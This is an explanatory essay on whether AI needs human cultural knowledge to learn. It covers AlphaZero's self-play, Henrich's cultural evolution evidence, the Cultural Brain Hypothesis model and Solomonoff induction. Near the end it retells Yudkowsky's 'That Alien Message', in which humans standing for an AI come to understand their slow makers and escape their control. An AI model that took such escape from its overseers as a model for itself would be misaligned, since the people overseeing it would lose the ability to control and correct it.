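# Would AI Need Human Cultural Knowledge to Learn, or Could a Better Learning Algorithm Do Without It?

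## What does it mean for an AI to learn without human knowledge?

An AI system can learn from human-made material, from its own trial and error, or from both. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, start by learning from a huge amount of human writing. A few game-playing programs have started with little more than the rules of a game and become better than any human player. Researchers disagree about which approach better shows where AI is going. Some think human society is a source of data that no learner can replace. Others think a good enough learning algorithm could rediscover what it needs, or produce its own data, and so surpass people.

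Most of what an adult can do was first worked out by someone else. *Cultural knowledge* is what people learn from others rather than discover alone, including language, skills, science, customs and records. A group has *cumulative culture* when its cultural knowledge has grown over generations beyond what any one member could have discovered alone. People acquire this knowledge through *social learning*, which means copying others or taking lessons from them, and add to it through *asocial learning*, which is their own trial and observation.

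In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games to copy. DeepMind (2017) described the method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) made a similar case for AI in general, predicting that what systems learn from their own experience will eventually dwarf the human data they use now. The significance of either claim depends on what counts as human knowledge, a phrase that covers more than it seems to.

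### The basic terms

A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns data or experience into ability, as distinct from what the system has learned. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, used one learning algorithm to master Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. *Human data* is anything people have made that a system trains on, such as a database of grandmaster games or a user's thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer.

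*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. For example, the model learns to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". It processes text in *tokens*, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The result of pretraining is a *base model*. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, describes the process as tweaking billions of connections until the network reproduces the patterns of human writing on the web. He notes that an untrained network also produces text, but nothing a person would find meaningful.

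*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. A chess program might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and shift towards the moves that led to wins. The *environment* is the real or simulated world in which a system acts and observes the results. For driving software, it could be a city street or a computer model of one. A *verifier* is a program or rule that automatically checks whether an answer or outcome is correct, such as a proof checker that accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof.

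*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learns by repeating a cycle of play and training. The program begins with random settings and plays both sides of the board. Before each move, it runs 800 simulated continuations, guided by a neural network that estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. When the game ends, the rules determine the result. Training then adjusts the network to bring its forecasts closer to the actual result and its move ratings closer to those the search produced. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

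*Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Someone who learns a card game in an evening is more sample efficient than a program that needs a million hands to play as well.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about whether AI needs human knowledge usually turn out to be about one of four things:

- The *necessity claim*: no AI could reach or pass human ability without human cultural knowledge.
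- The *head-start claim*: human cultural knowledge is replaceable, but it is much the cheapest way to begin.
- The *bypass claim*: a better learning algorithm could make human data unnecessary.
- The *living-source claim*: an advanced AI would go on needing living people as a source of information.

The necessity claim is incompatible with both the head-start and bypass claims, since each of those implies that a system could do without human data. The head-start and bypass claims can both be true, because human data can be worth using even if it isn't necessary. The living-source claim is about a later stage, after the AI has become capable, and doesn't follow from any of the others.

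People hold some of these claims and reject others. For example, the online essay *On the Shoulders of Giants* treats human knowledge as a head start but not a necessity. It grants that a system might make sense of the world with no help, but only if it were far more intelligent than humans. It argues that it would be easier to build a less intelligent system and let it absorb what people already know.

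Silver and Sutton lean towards learning without human knowledge, but they accept some human data as a starting point. Their main mathematical example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems, which began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. They also expect a small amount of human data to make a large amount of independent learning possible. But they reject the idea that a system could far surpass people by imitating them.

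One of Silver and Sutton's arguments could be used to support bypass and reject head-start altogether. They suggest that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems by animism, and that a present-day AI may be inheriting errors of ours that nobody has noticed. If those errors were hard enough to unlearn, human data would be a poor place to begin. Silver and Sutton do not go that far, and they do not measure how hard the errors would be to unlearn.

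In *AI Needs Us?*, Dekan argues that people would be a living source of knowledge for an AI, without claiming that an AI needs human knowledge to become intelligent. He starts from an AI that is already superintelligent and wants to know as much as possible. People are too complex to simulate perfectly, he argues, so such an AI would keep them around to observe. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI became intelligent, so it would apply equally to one that had never read a book.

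The reverse combination is also possible, in which an AI must read what people have written but can then do without the people. Similarly, a commenter replied to Dekan that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations of humanity, but would have no use for them once the simulations worked.

### How human knowledge gets into a system

Human knowledge can reach an AI by at least six routes. AlphaZero is a useful test case because its developers made an effort to keep that knowledge out.

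| Route | Example | In AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Books, web pages, published proofs | Closed |
| Demonstrations | Recorded expert games, a person steering a robot arm | Closed |
| Ratings | An expert picking the better of two answers | Closed |
| Choice of tasks and rewards | The decision that the system should play chess, and that winning is what counts | Open |
| Design of the environment | Rules written in code, a simulator of city traffic | Open |
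| The program itself | The layout of the network, the method of search | Open |

Silver, Hubert and colleagues list, in five points, the domain knowledge that AlphaZero used. The program had the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The shape of the network's inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board, and the encoding of moves reflected rules such as castling and promotion. The engineers also used the typical number of legal moves to scale the random noise that makes the program explore, and the typical length of a game to set a limit after which chess and shogi games ended as draws.

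This list is very short compared with what went into an ordinary chess program of the time, which had an opening book and hand-tuned formulas for king safety and pawn structure. But the rules are important because they define the environment, supply the reward, and act as a perfect verifier, all in a few pages of code. Most things worth learning don't come with anything like them.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the "without human knowledge" label was an overstatement. He writes the ability of any agent as a function of four things:

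cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to it. The AlphaGo family is some way from that. DeepMind's programmers wrote the tree search, the routine that explores moves and countermoves. They also chose convolutional layers, a network design that recognises a pattern wherever it appears on the board. For Go, they used the fact that the board looks the same after a rotation or a reflection. They left this out for chess, where it is false, and that decision required knowledge of both games.

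Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, but no rules and no tree search. He guesses that it would have failed at Go. His tally also mixes knowledge of Go with general knowledge of how to search, which is useful well beyond board games. That general knowledge is still cultural, because AlphaZero's built-in machinery came from engineers who had learned their trade from other engineers, whereas a baby's comes from evolution.

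Designers can further limit the human knowledge they give a system. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (2022) traces DeepMind's progress from AlphaGo, which used human games, expert knowledge and the rules, to AlphaZero, which had only the rules, and then to MuZero, which learned four games without knowing the rules in advance. People still chose the games and defined success. The report notes that in reinforcement learning projects, a designer typically chooses the reward and how the world is described to the system.

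Researchers have long disagreed about whether to build as little human knowledge as possible into an AI's program. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises Sutton's influential 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", which argues that the biggest advances have come from massive computing power and minimal built-in knowledge. Marcus reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told him in a 2017 debate that none of ten proposed built-in elements was necessary. Even on that view, the program cannot be entirely free of human input. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, a 1996 result that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Any learner has to generalise somehow from what it has seen, and the way an AI does so begins with choices that people made.

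Human knowledge can also reach an AI through its training environment, which is often built by people. This is easy to overlook because the environment looks like the world itself. According to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the driverless-car company Waymo said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. People at Waymo built the simulator, and a simulated pedestrian can only do what the simulator allows for.

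Silver and Sutton accept some human ratings as rewards but not others. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert decides whether a cake recipe is good before anyone bakes it. They allow a reward that comes from a person eating the cake and saying whether it was tasty, which they count as experience. They note in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of its experience is of people. So when a laboratory reports that a system learned with no human data, it usually means that the system had no text or demonstrations from people, and perhaps no ratings. Human knowledge can normally still reach the system by other routes.

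### Two meanings of "a better algorithm"

The claim that AI could bypass human knowledge depends on a better learning algorithm. "Better" can mean that the algorithm needs less data, or that it produces as much of its own data as it needs.

AlphaZero was better in that it produced its own data. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that it trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. A person who played ten games of chess every day for sixty years would play about 220,000, so AlphaZero played roughly two hundred times as many. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero needed about 20 million games to overtake Stockfish, the best chess program of the day, and collects ideas for learning from fewer. The whole run took only nine hours because 5,000 specialised chips were playing the games.

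Once trained, AlphaZero chose its moves with much less search than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Readers sometimes mistake this for sample efficiency, which concerns how much experience training takes. AlphaProof also learned largely from its own experience, generating a thousand proofs for every human one it started from.

Much of the later evidence that people cite for the power of better algorithms is of this kind. It shows that a system can replace human data with large amounts of data it generates itself, but not whether any system can learn a lot from a little data. The difference matters most where experience is slow or expensive to gather. An algorithm that makes its own data needs an environment where each attempt takes almost no time or money and something reliably tells good results from bad. Board games and formal mathematics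 offer both. A drug trial offers neither, so an AI without human records would need an algorithm that can learn from little data. Simulation can help with tasks between these extremes. Understanding AI accepts that simulation was good enough to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, with some caveats, but argues that the approach gets rapidly harder as tasks become more complex.

### What would count as evidence

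A single system that reached broad human ability without human text, demonstrations or ratings would refute the necessity claim. Repeated failures would make the claim more likely but not prove it, since a later algorithm might succeed. The head-start claim is the easiest to test, by training the same system with and without human data and comparing the resources each version needs to reach the same level. The claim is weaker wherever the version without human data needs no more than the other. Success without human data on open-ended tasks that have no ready-made verifier would support the bypass claim, and it would count against the claim if such systems stalled however much computing power they had. Success in one field does not show that the same methods will work in others. Marcus makes this point about AlphaZero, whose methods he expects to work less well the further a task is from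 two-player board games with nothing hidden. The living-source claim needs evidence that records and simulations leave out things about people that an advanced AI would have reason to want. A simulation that kept predicting people accurately without fresh observation of them would count against this claim.

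## Why might intelligence depend on inherited culture?

Much of the appeal of the claim that AI needs human cultural knowledge comes from the fact that people seem to need it. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that humans came to dominate the planet much more through accumulated know-how than through individual intelligence. He thinks that without this know-how, a person would not be much more generally intelligent than any other ape. If he is right, an AI with an excellent learning algorithm but no human records might be closer in ability to a clever ape than to a scientist.

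Henrich describes a feedback loop. Once a group has some useful know-how, such as cooking or making spears, individuals who are good at picking it up from others do better. Natural selection then favours bigger brains and better social learning, so the group can hold more know-how, and good learners gain even more. The loop is hard to start because a big brain uses a lot of energy and there is little know-how to learn at first. Henrich speculates that our ancestors got past this point after they came down from the trees, because life on the ground freed their hands for tools and predators pushed them into larger groups, where they had more chances to copy each other.

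Some of this know-how works even though nobody using it knows why. Bitter manioc, a root many people eat, contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's account of how people make it safe by extensive leaching and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the long term, so a cook who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for years. People who copy their elders' method will therefore do better than people who rely on their own experiments.

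### Toddlers, apes and stranded explorers

If people are simply better at thinking than other apes, a young child should beat an ape at every kind of problem. If evolution mainly equipped people to learn from each other, the child should be ahead only on social problems. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The researchers chose children this young because reading, arithmetic and school had not yet had much effect on them.

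Every participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks, they tracked a hidden reward as it moved, compared quantities, or used a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees beat the children at a few of these tasks, including the one with the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%.

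These results fit Henrich's argument, but the test compared toddlers with much more mature chimpanzees, which were ten years old on average. Humans might surpass chimpanzees at physical reasoning later in childhood, for biological or cultural reasons. The social tasks were also probably easier for the children because they had been talking for about a year and a human experimenter ran all the tests.

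The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all get similar scores, a tie between chimpanzees and children is weaker evidence that the two are equally good at physical reasoning.

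For adults, the best-known evidence comes from explorers stranded in places where local people were doing well. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) discuss Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. It had two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and when food ran short the men set out on foot. They all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat".

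To live as the Netsilik did, Franklin's men would have had to work out a great deal for themselves. Boyd and colleagues describe some of it:

- **Clothing.** The best parkas came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Boots needed a complicated double stitch to keep water out.
- **Heat.** With no trees to burn, people carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat with a moss wick.
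- **Food.** In winter, hunters found the holes where seals came up to breathe, smelled them to check that they were still in use, and then stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours.
- **Weapons.** Driftwood and antler make poor bows, so the Inuit lashed a web of sinew to the back of the bow to stop it breaking.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

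This comparison is far from a controlled experiment. Franklin had many more men to feed than Amundsen, some of them were ill, and histories of exploration tend to dwell on disasters. His men also had plenty of culture, but it was unsuited to the Arctic. Still, Amundsen learned in two winters what Franklin's men had failed to work out in about two years. This is good evidence that intelligent adults can't quickly reinvent a way of life, but it doesn't rule out that a more capable learner with more time could.

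Groups can also lose knowledge. The most famous example is Tasmania, where people's tools became simpler after the island was isolated from mainland Australia. In a 2004 paper, Henrich argued that this happened because the small population gave learners fewer skilled people to copy. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. Henrich and several co-authors defended this kind of explanation in the same journal. The case is hard to settle because people might stop making a tool either because they forgot how or because they no longer need it.

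The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer case. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Boyd and colleagues report that people remembered these things but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced them. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. This suggests that they had needed the tools all along.

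Herrmann and colleagues assert in passing, without testing it, that a child outside any human culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills". Feral children, who grew up with little or no human contact, are weak evidence that minds need culture, though people sometimes cite them. There are few cases, mostly with poor records, and the children usually lacked food, safety and affection as well as culture. Some may have had disabilities before they were abandoned. Human brains are also adapted to develop with company and speech, so we can learn little about a machine with a different design from the effects of taking these away.

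A better approach is to give ordinary children a problem and no demonstration. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* found that young children can invent some of the ways wild apes use tools, without copying anyone. That would make sense if unaided humans and apes start with roughly the same ability to invent. But these children had grown up among people, so the study tested particular inventions rather than minds without culture.

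### Did individual reasoning come first?

The psychologists Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think individual reasoning matters most. In their view, other animals have "dedicated intelligence", mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. Humans also have "improvisational intelligence", which lets them reason about cause and effect and devise a trap or extract a poison wherever they live. They say that humans occupy the *cognitive niche*, meaning that people survive by working things out. Social learning reduces the effort this takes, because people don't all have to work out the same things.

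Boyd and colleagues agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they don't think this is enough to explain human success. Franklin's men had as much improvisational intelligence as the Netsilik, and it didn't save them. Somebody still had to think of each part of the Inuit harpoon, but Henrich's side replies that no one person had to think of all of it. Many people of ordinary intelligence can each make small improvements and keep the good ones, and over generations they can produce something no genius could have invented alone. Even paper clips and dinner forks came after a series of worse versions.

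The ability to learn from others and the ability to learn alone may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. Both lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. We would expect this if evolving to learn from others also makes animals better at learning alone, but a comparison of only two species can't establish that.

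So the disagreement is about how much one mind can work out in one lifetime. Henrich has the better evidence for humans, but how much a person can work out depends on brain size and lifespan, and both could be very different for an AI.

### The Cultural Brain Hypothesis

Henrich and three colleagues turned his argument into a model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli et al., 2018). The model assumes that bigger brains need more energy and take longer to develop, but can hold more *adaptive knowledge*, which is anything an animal learns that helps it survive or reproduce. It also assumes that animals with more adaptive knowledge have more offspring or are less likely to die before they can have any.

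Their simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual has a brain of size *b*, which starts at 1, and an amount of knowledge *a*, which starts at 0 and can never exceed *b*. Genes determine brain size, how often an individual learns socially, how readily it learns from adults other than its parent, and how well it picks out the most knowledgeable ones. In the main runs, everyone starts as an asocial learner. Each generation then goes through four stages:

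1. **Birth.** Groups with more knowledge can support more members, and individuals with more knowledge tend to have more offspring. The young inherit their parent's genes, with some mutations.
2. **Learning.** Each newborn either copies its parent or learns alone. It may then get a second chance, either alone or by copying another adult, and keeps the result only if it is an improvement.
3. **Migration.** One individual in ten moves to another group.
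4. **Survival.** The risk of death rises with the square of brain size and falls with knowledge. With no knowledge at all, a brain of size 50 carries a 25% risk of death, and a brain of size 100 means certain death.

Copying can let a learner acquire the same knowledge with a smaller brain. An asocial learner acquires ζ*b* units of knowledge on average, where *b* is its brain size and ζ (zeta) is how effective learning alone is. A copier acquires τ*a*, where *a* is what its teacher knows and τ (tau) is how faithfully knowledge is copied. Suppose ζ is 0.5 and copying is perfect. To know 40 units, an asocial learner needs a brain of about size 80, but someone copying a teacher who knows 40 units needs only about size 40. Without counting the protection that knowledge provides, the risk of death is 64% with the larger brain and 16% with the smaller one.

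Exact copying can't create knowledge, but in the simulation copies vary at random, and a few turn out better than the original. If the young can recognise the most knowledgeable adults, they will tend to copy these lucky improvements and ignore the failures. This only works if copying is accurate enough. If τ is 0.75, the average copy loses a quarter of the teacher's knowledge, and lucky accidents have to make up that loss before they can add anything.

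Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations under many different settings. They counted a group as having cumulative culture if an average member would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge by learning alone. Most settings produced species that relied mainly on asocial learning. Four conditions made cumulative culture more likely:

- **Accurate copying.** τ had to be close to 1 if the species began with asocial learners. If social learning was already common, a value above about 0.85 was enough.
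- **Capable ancestors.** If individuals were poor at learning alone, there was little worth copying. If they were too good at it, copying struggled to catch on.
- **A rewarding environment.** Knowledge had to improve survival enough to pay for a larger brain.
- **Fairly even reproduction.** If the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, evolution quickly favoured large-brained asocial learners. Too little variation then remained for social learning to spread, and many of these populations died out.

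The simulation shows that Henrich's feedback loop could start among animals that don't copy each other, and offers a reason why it rarely does. Earlier models were criticized for assuming that the young learn from adults other than their parents, but in this one that habit can evolve. The simulation can't show that human evolution went this way, and its match with real animals is uneven. In simulated species that mostly learn socially, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period is 0.17 in those simulated species and 0.61 in real primates, although the two studies didn't measure quite the same period.

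Other theories predict some of the same correlations. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the cultural explanation is compatible with the idea that brains grew to outwit rivals or attract mates. The explanation works for any skill that is mentally demanding, helps its owner reproduce and has to be copied accurately. The condition about capable ancestors also partly supports Pinker, since the simulated species needed to be fairly good at learning alone before culture could take off.

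### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the model gives an AI any reason to learn socially. He argues that social learning benefited humans because the resources a brain needs grow faster than its size, and because people die. An AI doesn't have to die, and he expects the resources it needs to grow in proportion to its size.

He illustrates this with an example. Suppose there are 100 units of knowledge to discover, and each takes one unit of learning capacity. One learner of size 100 could discover them all. Alternatively, 100 learners of size 3 could each use one unit of capacity to discover something and two to learn from the other learners.

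| | Cost equal to size | Cost equal to size squared |
|---|---|---|
| One learner of size 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 learners of size 3 | 300 | 900 |

The group uses far fewer resources than the single learner if resource use rises with the square of a learner's size, as in the simulation. If resource use is proportional to size, the single learner uses fewer, and Shah thinks AI is closer to this case.

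The example leaves out the brain size needed to store copied knowledge, which the original simulation includes. Shah's 100 learners can all end up with the full 100 units in brains of size 3. In the simulation, brain size limits how much each learner can know, whether they discovered it or copied it. Every learner would need a brain of at least size 100 to hold all 100 units. The group's total cost would then be 10,000 if cost is proportional to size and 1,000,000 if it rises with the square. The single learner's cost would be lower in both cases.

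So a penalty that rises faster than brain size can't be the only reason social learning helps in the simulation. Every animal needs the knowledge in its own head, and copying it is easier than rediscovering it. In the earlier example, the copier needed a brain half the size of the asocial learner's, which would be an advantage even if the penalty were proportional to size. Muthukrishna and colleagues also tried a penalty that rises exponentially and found no important difference, but they don't report trying a proportional one. Shah's figures make more sense if the learners specialise, as people do, and ask each other for what they don't know, because then nobody has to store everything.

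It's also unclear whether the computing power AI needs is proportional to its size. Doubling the size of a language model roughly doubles the computing power it needs to process each token. If its developers also double the training data, training takes about four times as much computing power, which is closer to the right-hand column of the table.

A defender of the cultural account replied to Shah that social learning would be much more useful if AI developers ran into hardware limits. Shah agreed that this could be a reason to learn from humans, but said that doing so would only get an AI to human level. Beyond that, he argued, more expensive hardware raises the cost of both options equally, so the single learner is still the better option. This answer works if the limit is the price of hardware, but not if there is a maximum size for any one system. Suppose the maximum were 20, with two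 units set aside for social learning. At least six systems would have to share the work, at a total cost of 112 if cost is proportional to size. They would have to learn socially, though they could learn from each other rather than from people.

Shah's point about death is stronger. When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost except what it passed on. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses this to explain why human abilities grew so quickly once culture took hold. He estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution does.

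His calculation assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update in that time. He also assumes that only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of its culture. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives 120,000, which he rounds down.

Pope means these assumptions to be conservative, but he doesn't measure any of them. He counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, which acts on many genes across a whole population. He thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, but it could be worth much less. The fraction that survives is also a guess, and much of what each generation learns, such as its native language, was already known to the previous one. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, though, culture would still be about 100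 times faster than genes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich also say in *The cultural evolution of technology* that culture produces useful tools much more rapidly than genetic evolution, so the claim that culture is faster is less doubtful than Pope's estimate of how much faster.

Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Pope responds that the amount they pass on has stopped growing, so each generation gets the same benefit, whereas human culture keeps growing. He regards culture as a way around a problem that AI developers don't have to recreate. They can save a trained system, copy it and keep training it, so it doesn't need descendants to preserve what it has learned. This weakens the claim that AI needs human cultural knowledge, because humans may depend on culture for reasons that don't apply to AI.

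Even a learner that never died would need years to discover that badly prepared manioc slowly poisons people. Human culture already contains the results of many such trials, and a bigger memory would not let the learner repeat the trials any faster.

Shah himself expects AI to learn socially in practice, because this lets it use what people already know. This is the head-start claim, and his example shows how large the advantage could be. If people have already discovered the 100 units, a new learner can use two units of capacity for social learning instead of 100 for discovery. Storing the knowledge would take more capacity, but the learner would still not have to repeat the discoveries.

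## How little data could an ideal learner manage with?

In Shah's example, discovering each unit of knowledge takes one unit of capacity. Supporters of the bypass claim expect a better learning algorithm to need much less. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical study of information and complexity, proposed a theory that describes how far this requirement could fall if computing power were unlimited.

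### Solomonoff induction

Imagine a learner that watches a string of 0s and 1s and, before each new bit, gives a probability that it will be a 1. Text, video and instrument readings can all take this form. A hypothesis is any computer program that assigns probabilities to such strings, and the learner considers every possible program at once:

1. It starts by giving each program a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so simple hypotheses start ahead.
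2. It predicts the next bit by taking the weighted average of what all the programs predict.
3. When the bit arrives, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the bit. Then it rescales the weights and repeats from step 2.

For example, suppose the program for a fair coin is 5 bits long and the program for "always 1" is 8 bits long. The fair coin starts out eight times as probable as "always 1". Each 1 halves that ratio, so the two are equally probable after three 1s. After ten, "always 1" is 128 times as probable as the fair coin.

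Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the learner's total error has a ceiling. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really generates the data. Then

Σ E[(*p*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K* ≈ 0.35*K*

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the learner gives to a 1 at step *t*, *μ*ₜ is the true probability, and E means the average over all the strings the process might produce. The sum covers every step of an infinite sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an upper bound twice as large, because its sum includes the error on both possible outcomes.

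The proof assumes that the average includes the true program, with a starting weight of 2^(−*K*). The learner therefore always assigns the data at least 2^(−*K*) times the probability that the true process assigns them. If we measure surprise in bits, with one bit for each halving of probability, the learner's total surprise is at most *K* bits more than that of someone who knew the true program from the start. Bad forecasts count toward this limit, which stays the same however much data the learner sees.

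If *K* is 1,000 bits, about as much as a 125-character sentence, the total squared error is at most 347. Each forecast that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to that total, so on average the learner makes fewer than 1,400 such forecasts, even if the string never ends. It needs no teacher or human data. Marcus Hutter, who built a theory of general AI on Solomonoff's work, concludes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the problem of an unknown environment is "solved for all problems of inductive type".

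The ceiling is less useful for short strings. The squared error on one bit can't be more than 1, so a ceiling of 347 doesn't restrict the errors in the first 347 bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the result as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

It also assumes that some program generates the whole string, including any randomness in it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study strings where only some bits have to follow a pattern, such as every second bit repeating the one before. Earlier work had shown that the chance of error on the patterned bits shrinks to zero. They show that for some patterns these chances still add up to infinity. The sum of the squared chances is finite, but the upper bound they prove for it grows exponentially with the length of the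 program for the pattern.

### Why nobody can build it

The learner would have to run every program to work out the exact weights, but some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them all. A real computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that these approximations don't necessarily get closer to the exact values at each step.

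A cleverer shortcut wouldn't help either. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives an argument based on one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that runs on a computer, a simple program can build a string bit by bit, each time adding whichever bit the predictor rates as less likely to come next. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on any bit of this string, so no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

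The program that defeats the predictor is barely longer than the predictor, because it only has to run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. So a learner able to master every pattern of up to a million bits must be roughly a million bits long. This counts against a short algorithm that can learn anything, but a short algorithm could still learn most of what matters, since natural patterns aren't designed to defeat a particular learner.

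The choice of programming language also affects the result. In a language with a built-in command for Einstein's equations, general relativity would be a very short program. Switching languages changes every *K* by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two, but that amount can be enormous. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for real systems to approach. Sterkenburg replies that any working predictor counts as an approximation to it in some suitably chosen language, so advising designers to approximate it gives them very little guidance.

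Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, writes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that practical approximations use data much less efficiently than the ideal learner. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose average score in training is within *η* (eta) bits of the ideal learner's. In the worst case, its total error is *K* + *η* × 2^*K*, ignoring constant factors. If *η* is only 0.001 and *K* is 30, the second term is about a million.

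The penalty is this large because the ideal learner gives complicated worlds very little weight, so a predictor can do terribly in one of them with almost no effect on its training score. The extra error, averaged over all worlds by weight, is at most 0.69*η*, which is tiny. An almost ideal learner could therefore do very well on average and badly in the one world we care about. Li and Teng show that developers can reduce this risk by devoting a fixed share of the training data to the neglected kind of world. Human text might provide that data for our world, which is a reason to use it even with an excellent algorithm.

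### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used Solomonoff induction to argue that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about seven weeks they have sent a single picture of 4,194,304 bits, and then they stop for ten years.

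Scientists spend the decade developing theories, and two survive. One treats the picture as a view of objects in a five-dimensional space. The next picture supports this theory and shows some of the objects moving. The third provides information about acceleration, and scientists make major revisions to the theory. By the fifth, there is almost nothing left to learn. People eventually understand the aliens who sent the message far better than the aliens understand them, and they use this knowledge to escape the aliens' control. In the story, the humans represent an AI and the slow, rather dim aliens represent us.

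Yudkowsky then claims that, in the real world, a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He thinks it might even guess relativity from one frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends. He accepts that limited data restricts what anyone can learn, because one bit can, on average, rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But a single picture can contain millions of bits, and the laws of physics are short.

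One commenter objected that the scientists in the story already had a lifetime of rich experience, and that a mind that had only ever received the flickering would never have developed. The scientists also had calculus, computers and centuries of physics. The story is therefore a better illustration of how far a well-educated civilisation can get with a little new data than of learning without inherited knowledge.

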